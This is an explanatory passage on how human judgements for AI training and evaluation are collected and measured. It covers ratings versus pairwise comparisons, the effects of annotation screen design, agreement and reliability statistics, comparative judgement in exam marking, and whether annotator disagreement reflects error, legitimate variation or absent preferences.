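The comparison-trained reward model had a clear lead when people compared answers. The lead disappeared when people rated them, though the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the other model was better. The reversal was clearer when Bansal and colleagues used a different type of reward model and had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the drafts. The ratings-trained version had the higher win rate under ratings (47.7% against 42.0%) and the lower under comparisons (43.9% against 47.3%). A developer who tested with only one template would have picked the system trained on that template.

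### The same experts under both templates

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both rate and compare paintings, so that differences between experts would not be mistaken for differences between templates. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 50 paintings per genre. They judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality separately. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to illustrate the scores. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their genre and could declare a tie.

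The experts agreed with one another more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W in the table measures how similar their rankings were, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For the middle two rows, Zhao, Lin and colleagues converted the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. The last row shows how often each template put three paintings in the right order, with one painting from each of three rough quality tiers that the experts had agreed on in discussion.

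| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Pairs on which at least four agreed | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Trios of paintings in the right order | 92% | 86% |

The gap was widest for overall quality and artistic conception and narrowest for colour, so the template seems to matter more when a criterion is vague. Part of the problem with ratings was that experts habitually used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings to which they gave a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons left less room for such habits but didn't remove them. At least one expert never declared a tie, while another declared one for about a quarter of the pairs.

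Two features of the design favour comparisons. The experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. They also spent about 108 hours comparing and only 7 hours rating. Zhao, Lin and colleagues found that comparisons kept their advantage when both templates supplied the same number of judgements. They didn't equalise the hours, which would matter more to a developer with a fixed budget.

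Even with this advantage, comparisons could not replace ratings, because they gave the three genres no common scale. For each genre and criterion, Zhao, Lin and colleagues therefore chose up to six paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. They kept the scores of these "anchors" near their ratings and used the comparisons to order the rest. Two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores then differed by an average of 0.157 points on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.282 without anchors. Some of that improvement is automatic, because both methods used the same anchors. The result shows that ratings can anchor a scale, but not that the experts' idea of a 5 is right.

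### Five screens for the same tweets

Smaller changes can affect the results too. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. The 3,000 tweets and the definitions were the same in every version, and three people labelled each tweet per version. Only the arrangement of the questions changed:

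| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

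Each label's share varied by about seven percentage points, and because of the random assignment, differences between the people are unlikely to explain this. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which produced the fewest labels of either kind, is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. When people went through all the tweets twice, they applied whichever label came second less often than people who started with it. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made people less careful in the second round.

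They then trained a separate BERT model, an older type of language model, on the labels from each version and tested each one on labels from all five. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels did worst, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

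Unlike Bansal's reward models, these models had no advantage on labels collected in the same way as their training data. One possible reason is that annotators chose from the same yes-or-no answers in all five versions, whereas ratings and comparisons require different kinds of judgement. The models' predictions also varied less between versions than the annotators' labels did. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the majority labels from any two versions, and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the trained models' predictions. Much of the disagreement over individual tweets was probably ordinary variation among small groups of people, which training partly averaged out.

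### Which items are affected, and is either template right?

The verdict is especially likely to change with the template when items are similar in quality. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had crowdworkers judge how faithful summaries were to news articles. The workers either rated each summary from 1 to 5 or picked the most and least faithful of four, one from each of four models. In one collection, the models were almost equally good, with average ratings between 3.86 and 4.02. In the other, the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43. Tang and colleagues split the workers into two groups and correlated the groups' scores for the models. The correlation was 0.46 with ratings and 0.88 with picks for the similar models, and 0.93 and 0.90 for the more varied ones. Correlations based on four models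 are rough, but Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the templates disagreed about the winner, the two answers' ratings were 1.28 points apart on average, compared with 1.58 when they agreed.

Kern and colleagues cite decades of survey research in which small changes in wording altered people's answers, such as asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements rather than whether it should "allow" them. They note that questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts.

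People may feel that comparisons represent them better than ratings do. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 people judge ten famous paintings with one to five stars, with any whole number they liked, and by choosing between every possible pair. Each person then saw their three rankings, without knowing which was which, and said which best fitted their taste. Leaving out ties, 243 people preferred the ranking from pairs, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from free numbers. But comparing pairs required 45 judgements per person and could separate paintings that had the same number of stars. The final question was also a side-by-side comparison, which may have favoured a ranking made in the same way.

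Comparing options side by side sometimes exposes a mistake. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one dinner set valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones. The larger set contained the same 24 pieces, so its owner could throw away the broken ones and still have more. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one.

Other reversals don't have a correct answer. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of a dispute between neighbours with two possible settlements. One gave participants $600 and their neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants saw the settlements side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated them separately, 71% rated the equal split higher. Comparing the settlements drew attention to the extra $100, while rating them separately drew attention to the unfairness,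 and a reasonable person can care about both.

Neither template is therefore always the right standard for judging the other. Chatbot users normally see one answer, so a rating may be closer to their experience. A slightly dull phrase that an annotator notices only next to a livelier one might never bother them. But if the answer omits a drug warning, the user may come to harm without noticing the omission, and an annotator who saw a fuller answer would have been more likely to catch it.

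Kern and colleagues leave open whether each tweet has one true hate speech label, in which case the differences between their five versions are errors, or whether the differing labels are equally valid. If they are equally valid, whoever arranged the questions has changed what counts as hate speech without changing the definition. Kern and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes such labels also document how the screen was designed.

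## Does more agreement mean better measurement?

Developers can measure how often annotators agree using only their labels. Checking whether the labels are right requires a reference to compare them with, which most judgements of quality lack. Developers therefore usually report agreement, and readers easily mistake it for accuracy.

### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, and it can be high by chance. Suppose two annotators each label 95 of 100 replies harmless and 5 harmful, but only one reply is labeled harmful by both. They agree on 92 replies, 91 harmless and one harmful. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on an average of 90.5.

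Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often annotators would be expected to agree if they assigned labels at random, with each annotator using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In this example it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

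Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items. On a numerical scale, it can also count ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For two annotators and yes-or-no labels, alpha is usually close to kappa.

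All three measures compare annotators only with one another. If both annotators had swapped every label for its opposite, none of the three values would have changed.

### A clear rule for the wrong thing

Suppose a developer wants to know which of 100 replies are helpful, meaning that the person who asked could solve their problem with the reply. Half of them are. To keep the labels consistent, the developer tells annotators that "helpful" means at least three steps. Counting steps is easy, so two annotators agree on 95 replies. About half the replies pass, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90. But some problems need only one step, and some four-step replies are wrong, so each annotator's labels match the developer's original definition on only about 65 replies.

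A second developer asks annotators whether the reply would solve the problem. The question takes more thought, and each annotator judges 90 of the 100 replies correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 replies and both are wrong on 1, so they agree on 82.

| | Three-step rule | Looser instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Replies on which two annotators agree | 95 | 82 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.64 |
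| Replies each annotator gets right | about 65 | 90 |
| Replies a majority of three gets right | about 65 | 97 |

The last row gives the results when each developer hires a third annotator and takes the majority verdict. Under the looser instruction, all three annotators are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right on 97 replies. Under the three-step rule, the majority corrects occasional miscounts because annotators make them separately. But the annotators share the rule's errors, so voting only brings the labels closer to a rule that is wrong on 35 replies.

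The 97% therefore depends on the errors being independent. If all three annotators fall for confident prose, they will be wrong about the same replies, and their kappa will go up. The example also assumes that each reply has one right label, which is false when annotators disagree for legitimate reasons.

### Reliability sets a ceiling

Classical test theory, the traditional theory of exam scores, treats each score as a true score plus random error. The "true" score is the average that the same procedure would produce over endless repetitions, and it need not be the quality that anyone wanted to measure. Under the three-step rule, it is whether the reply has three steps. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

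reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

To assess validity, researchers often correlate scores with a criterion, meaning some other measure of the same quality, such as a later exam. Random error is unrelated to the criterion, so it weakens the correlation by a known amount:

correlation of scores with criterion = correlation of true scores with criterion × √reliability

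A correlation can't be greater than 1, so the correlation between scores and any criterion can't be greater than the square root of the scores' reliability. With a reliability of 0.49, for example, it can't be greater than 0.7.

The invented example fits this formula. When labels are evenly split, being right on 90 replies out of 100 amounts to a correlation of 0.8 with the target. The looser labels have a reliability of 0.64, and its square root is also 0.8, so they are as good as their reliability allows and their only flaw is noise. The three-step labels have a ceiling of 0.95 but a correlation of only about 0.3, and more consistent counting won't help.

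Researchers can use the ceiling to judge whether two methods measure the same thing. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) correlated the average of 17 examiners' marks on each of 150 English exam essays with scores from pairwise comparisons, which educators call comparative judgement. The comparison scores had a reliability of 0.721, so the correlation could be at most 0.85 even if the average marks were perfectly reliable. The correlation was 0.80, which suggests that both methods rewarded much the same skills.

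*Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, a study of essays by learners of English, found a larger gap. Comparison scores had a reliability of 0.82, and rubric scores had a reliability of 0.94. Measurement error limits the expected correlation between two sets of scores to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, here 0.88. The actual correlation was 0.67. The rubric's reliability came from a larger and more varied set of essays, so the real ceiling was probably lower, but the two methods may well have measured somewhat different things.

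The learners' essays also show that reliability depends on what people are judging. In an earlier study by Sims and colleagues, judges of shorter essays with a wider range of quality reached a reliability of about 0.90 after 11 comparisons per essay. The longer, more similar essays needed about 25 comparisons to pass 0.80. The second group of judges may have been just as good, because similar essays are harder to tell apart. For the same reason, a developer could raise a reliability figure just by adding some very poor replies to the set.

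### When higher reliability lowers validity

Making a test more reliable can make it a worse measure of the same ability, though the formula seems to imply otherwise. The psychologist Jane Loevinger pointed this out in 1954 and called it the attenuation paradox. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces it to 1940s work on tests made up of equally difficult questions. If the answers were perfectly correlated, anyone who got one question right would get them all right. The test would be perfectly reliable, but it could give only two scores, zero and full marks, so it couldn't separate an excellent student from an adequate one. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, calculated that scores on a 100-question test follow ability most closely when the correlation between questions is below 0.3.

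Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, simulated the paradox with a 40-question test and 1,000 groups of 114 imaginary people. Abilities were nearly equal within some groups and varied widely within others. As the range of abilities widened, reliability kept rising. The correlation between scores and the simulated abilities rose at first, then fell, because more and more people's scores bunched near the top and bottom of the scale.

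The paradox is about test questions, not the people who mark them, but a checklist is built much like a test. Suppose a checklist for medical advice has ten criteria, and every reply that mentions seeing a doctor meets all ten while every other reply meets none. The totals will look very consistent, but they carry no more information than a single criterion.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real tests. He also replied to Loevinger that the usual correlation coefficient, which measures straight-line relationships, is the wrong measure here. With one that allows for a curve, the paradox shrinks but doesn't disappear. Tucker accepted the theory but, as Engelhard recounts in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, still considered it safer for reliabilities to be too high.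 The three-step rule, which makes labels more reliable by changing what they measure, is a simpler problem and probably a more common one in AI work.

### Fifteen examiners and three ways to mark an essay

Essay marking offers a test of whether reliability and validity rise together. Most pupils in England take GCSE exams at 16, and one examiner normally marks each English essay using a detailed mark scheme. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had 15 examiners try three quicker methods that combine several people's judgements. Each method had its own set of 150 essays.

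For comparisons, the examiners picked the better essay in each pair. For rank ordering, they sorted packs of ten from best to worst. For levels-only marking, they gave each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and another from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within the level. Only ten of the examiners did this marking, and five of them marked each essay.

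Walland and Benton also calculated a "predictive value" for each method, which is the correlation between its scores and the marks the same students received for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Reliability | Predictive value | Hours for 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detailed mark | 1 | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.64 | 149 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 122 |
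| Comparisons | 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 304 |
| Comparisons | about 19 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 568 |
| Rank ordering | 2 packs | 0.69 | 0.54 | 102 |
| Rank ordering | 7.5 packs | 0.92 | 0.64 | 381 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 261 |

Within each method, reliability and predictive value rose together as examiners added judgements, but this pattern did not hold across methods. Rank ordering had the highest reliability, 0.92, but predicted performance on the other essay about as well as one ordinary mark did.

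Walland and Benton warn against drawing strong conclusions from this contrast. The rank-ordered essays may have been harder to predict from, since their original exam marks also had the lowest predictive value, 0.60. The differences in predictive value among the three new methods were not statistically significant. Only comparisons with about 19 judgements per essay and levels-only marking with three or more markers predicted significantly better than the single mark.

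The reliability figures are even harder to compare. Walland and Benton calculated reliability one way for comparisons and rank ordering and another way for levels-only marking, and the scores were on different scales. They had no reliability figure of their own for the single mark, so they used a range from an earlier study of 11-year-olds' writing.

Looking at changes within one method is safer. Levels-only reliability rose from 0.63 with one marker to 0.90 with five, and predictive value rose from 0.62 to 0.73. By the square-root formula, predictive value should have risen to about 0.74 if the extra markers only removed random error.

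Comparisons don't follow the formula so well. With four judgements per essay, the reliability of 0.38 implies that the predictive value can't exceed 0.62, and it was already 0.61. Getting that close to the limit would require an almost perfect match between the underlying scores and the marks on the other essay, which is hard to believe. The reliability figure was probably too low when there were so few judgements, so its later rise to 0.87 exaggerates the improvement.

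Predictive value also has limits, and Walland and Benton avoid calling it validity. A single examiner had marked the other essay too. If that mark was about as reliable as the borrowed range suggests, even a perfect method could reach a correlation of only about 0.78 to 0.85. Shared errors would raise the correlation. If examiners tend to favour neat handwriting, for example, a student with neat handwriting gains on both essays.

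### Does comparing help, or just having more judgements?

Supporters of comparative judgement often say it works because people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one. But its scores also rest on many more judgements than an ordinary mark does, which could also explain why it works. To separate these explanations, Benton and Gallacher built a set of comparisons that nobody had made.

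They started with a real study in which 16 examiners had compared random pairs from the 150 essays. Seventeen other examiners had marked all the same essays in the ordinary way. For every real comparison, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of these other examiners had given the two essays and declared the essay with the higher mark the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They matched each judge in the real study with a different marker, so that the rebuilt comparisons also pooled many people's views. They then calculated scores from the real and rebuilt comparisons with the same statistical model and correlated both with the students' other results in English:

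| Scores based on | Judgements per essay | Examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

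The rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so seeing two essays side by side had no visible benefit. Some of comparative judgement's advantage over a single mark came from the statistics. When Benton and Gallacher adjusted single marks for each examiner's severity and use of the scale, the correlations rose to 0.51 and 0.58, closing between a third and a half of the gap. They conclude that comparative judgement is essentially multiple marking with a simple mark scheme and some statistical processing. Its main strength is speed, since each comparison took about 3.5 minutes and covered two essays.

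Benton and Gallacher's data also include an adaptive version of the study, in which software used the results so far to choose the next pairs. Its reported reliability was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, but its scores predicted both outcomes slightly less well. Benton and Gallacher conclude that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient.

A study for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, also found little difference between methods once judgements were pooled. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, Holmes, Black and Morin had 12 to 15 examiners rank and compare 60 answers to each of three history questions. Six to eight examiners per question had already marked these answers, and some of them also took part in the ranking and comparing. Averaged over the questions, the pooled scores from marking, ranking and comparing correlated with students' marks on a second paper at 0.56 to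 0.58. For one question, the correlation was 0.47 for a single examiner's marks, 0.54 for two examiners' and 0.62 for the whole team's. With individual rankings, it rose in nearly the same way, from 0.49 to 0.55 to 0.65.

Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, avoided pooling by looking at one decision at a time. For each pair of exam scripts an examiner had compared, Gill checked whether the examiner's choice or the scripts' original marks better reflected the two students' results on other papers. The marks did better in 16 of 20 datasets, although some of these were subsets of the same study. In one English exam, the correlation was 0.66 for decisions based on marks and 0.57 for examiners' choices.

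Gill offers two explanations. Quick overall choices may be less accurate, or they may reward skills that the marks on other papers don't reflect. If the second is right, the test is unfair to comparisons, because it uses marks to predict other marks. Walland, Benton and a colleague checked this on the essays Walland and Benton had used. They scored the second essay with comparisons as well, and the predictive value of comparisons didn't change.

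### How many judgements are enough?

If most of the benefit comes from pooling, the methods should be compared by how much useful information they give per hour, and results on this differ. Benton and Gallacher found that comparisons took about as long as triple marking but predicted only as well as double marking. Holmes and colleagues estimated that comparisons could match double marking in 12.5 minutes per answer instead of about 30. But they had no data on marking times, so they assumed that marking took about as long as ranking. Their estimate also relied on about five judgements per answer, close to the point where the statistical model stopped working properly. In Walland and Benton's study, three levels-only marks predicted as well as ten comparisons in about half the time.

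*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons from many fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. It also recommends aiming for 0.8 on the usual reliability coefficient instead of the customary 0.7. In Walland and Benton's study, reliability was only 0.75 at ten comparisons per essay and passed 0.8 at fourteen, so a developer would do well to check the reliability before stopping.

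### Lawyers did better with comparisons

Pooling can't explain every advantage of comparisons. For *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had practising lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, using both detailed rubrics and comparisons. The researchers had prompted a language model to produce three versions of each piece at different quality levels, so they knew the intended order without relying on either template. The rank correlation with that order, averaged over the tasks, was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half the time.

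Direct comparisons still did better than rubric scores when judgements were taken one at a time, favouring the better version 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. This agrees with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from people's numerical estimates, but conflicts with Gill's results.

The mark schemes may explain the difference. Gill's examiners had been trained to use theirs, and exam boards design such schemes to cover qualities that the other papers also reward. The legal rubrics added and subtracted points for separate items, and the prompts may have changed qualities that few of those items covered. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these rubrics and this way of creating differences in quality. They also compared only two templates, so we don't know whether averaging a few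 lawyers' quick overall ratings, as was done with the levels-only marks, would have worked as well as the comparisons.

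## What does disagreement between annotators mean?

Pooling judgements improves a score when annotators apply the same standard but err in different directions. If they apply different standards, the pooled score may match nobody's view. A developer therefore needs to know why annotators disagree, which the pooled score doesn't show.

### One vote, four explanations

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked door without the key, and it explains how to pick the lock. Five annotators must say whether the reply is harmful. Three say no and two say yes. The two could have had any of these reasons:

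| Source of disagreement | Why two annotators said yes | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | They misread the reply or clicked the wrong button | Asking them again |
| Ambiguous item | The user didn't say whose door it was, and they pictured a burglar while the others pictured a tenant | More context |
| Different readings of the criterion | They took "harmful" to mean "could help someone do harm", and the others took it to mean "likely to cause harm" | A clearer definition |
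| Different values | All five agree on the facts and the definition, but these two would accept less risk of burglary for the sake of people who are locked out | A decision about whose view should count |

All four cases have the same three-to-two split, so a majority vote labels each one "not harmful", and recording the split doesn't distinguish them. A developer who assumes that the two annotators in the minority were wrong is right only in the first case. More annotators would help in that case, but if the disagreement comes from a difference in values, a hundred more would only give a better estimate of how many people hold each view.

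### From noise to label variation

Developers have usually treated the minority's labels as noise. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption on a task that looks fairly objective, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked 50 people to rate each pair of sentences on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

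If people make random errors around one right answer, their judgements should form a single hump. For each pair of sentences, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten judgements and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several humps. They then checked which better predicted the held-back judgements. Most pairs had one hump, but about 20% had a substantial second one. The extra humps generally improved the predictions, so they weren't due to chance. In one case, people split over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully.

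Adding context may not always resolve such splits. In a part of their study that they call exploratory, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters either two words, two sentences containing those words, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the rescaled ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts demand more effort, which could explain some of the increase, but fatigue should widen a hump rather than add a second one. The evidence for extra humps also grew from words to sentences, though not from sentences to paragraphs.

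*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the current term, "label variation", for differences between annotators that reflect defensible readings or values rather than mistakes such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. Plank divides methods into those that resolve variation, by taking a majority vote or discarding contested items, and those that keep it, for example by training a model on the share of annotators who chose each label. Even researchers who keep the variation in training mostly test their models against a single "correct" label, which hides much of what the models have learned.

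How to treat disagreement depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale. At one end, annotators report observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, and a different answer is probably an error. In the middle, they identify patterns that guidelines can define but that leave some ambiguity, such as what a blurry picture shows. At the other end, they make judgements that draw on their own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. Items within one task can also differ. If annotators must pick out opinionated religious speech, nearly all will leave out "Easter is a Christian holiday", but they may well disagree about a sentence that pities some suffering men and ends with "Bless them!"

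Kraus and Kroll also retell the story of a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, that forced agreement on a subjective task. The group wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television and achieved high agreement. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a programme of comic home recordings, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

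Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should preserve variation between annotators for its own sake, because it represents the diversity of human values. (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself.) They describe an earlier shift from treating this variation as noise to using it to improve models. They accept that some decisions need one answer. For example, a court must issue a single ruling, but it can publish the dissenting opinions alongside it.

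### What people disagree about when they judge chatbots

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets used to train chatbots. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference between the ratings. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 originally left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

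Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100. These are the main ones, apart from disputes over when and how a chatbot should refuse a request:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
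| Request open to more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is a mistake. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The chatbot could reasonably introduce itself as a server, as it did in one response, or display a command prompt and wait for input, as it did in the other.

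Xu and colleagues cite this study as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disagreements. That fits the numbers in the last row, which covers pairs in which a response contained a false statement or another fault that some annotators overlooked or considered less serious than others did. But the row doesn't quite measure annotators' mistakes, because those who considered a fault less serious may have had a different view of what matters. None of the categories covers wrong clicks, which can't be detected from the responses. The study gives good evidence that most contested pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about, but it can't show that every dissenting annotator disagreed for that reason.

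The causes in the table also don't correspond neatly to the four sources. An annotator who chose the 53-word answer may have interpreted "better" as "quicker to use", or may simply like short answers. Zhang and colleagues had to infer the cause from the text. Three of them independently labelled the same samples and agreed moderately (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). Standard reward models don't distinguish between these causes, and they score contested pairs almost as decisively as pairs on which annotators agree.

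### Asking for one view or for many

A developer can influence how much annotators disagree by telling them whose view to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions. Prescriptive instructions ask annotators to set aside their own opinions and apply the one view spelled out in the guidelines. A social media company needs these labels to train a model that enforces its content policy. Descriptive instructions ask annotators what they themselves think. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ between groups needs these answers.

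Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows their agreement, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
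| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group was told that there were criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions. The two groups also split over much the same posts. Annotators seem to fall back on their own views unless the guidelines are detailed enough to replace them. A developer who writes "choose the more helpful response" with a one-line definition of "helpful" is therefore probably collecting opinions, even if they meant to apply a standard.

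Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement is a sign that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. Agreement is therefore a useful but imperfect check on the work. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may be what the researcher hoped to find, so low agreement doesn't show that the labels are bad. But mistakes are harder to spot, because there is no official answer to check a label against.

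Both approaches have drawbacks. Prescriptive guidelines require someone to choose which view to enforce, and that person may ignore minorities. Outsiders can at least read the written guidelines and object. Descriptive labels represent a population only if enough of its members take part, which is expensive. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that recruited 641 people to judge the toxicity of just 15 texts.

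They warn most strongly against failing to choose, which produces labels that neither apply one standard consistently nor show the range of opinion. This can easily happen in preference collection. For example, a vendor's annotators may receive a long document of rules and then be asked which response they prefer.

### Are the answers preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think that many annotators have no preference to report, especially on questions of value. Defenders of label variation, by contrast, usually assume that annotators who disagree hold different preferences. Training on human feedback assumes that an annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling answers reveals the truth when annotators differ. Most of the debate has been about the third assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues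 argue that the first two have to hold first, because a developer can't sensibly combine preferences, or adapt a chatbot to each person's, if the recorded answers aren't preferences.

They describe three ways this can happen. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion, given perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. A constructed preference is one a person assembles on the spot from whatever comes to mind, as people may do when they choose one bet but put a higher price on another. It carries some information about what the person cares about, but a different wording might have brought other considerations to mind. A measurement artefact is an answer caused by a failure of the task, such as a confusing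 screen or a response the annotator didn't read.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all feedback is like this. When one answer is clearly better, they expect most people to have a stable preference for it. To find out which answers are stable, they propose four checks:

| Consistency check | What the developer does | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | Shows the annotator the same item again later | A non-attitude |
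| Wording | Rephrases the item without changing its meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swaps the positions of the two responses | Careless or hasty judging |
| Across items | Compares answers to different items about the same value | No coherent position, or a real view that hasn't settled |

These checks can't detect when annotators read a criterion differently. Two annotators may both pass all four even if one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other always takes it to mean "comforting".

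Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive.

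The 44 cases don't show how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on the researchers' own judgement. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine a plausible preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category.

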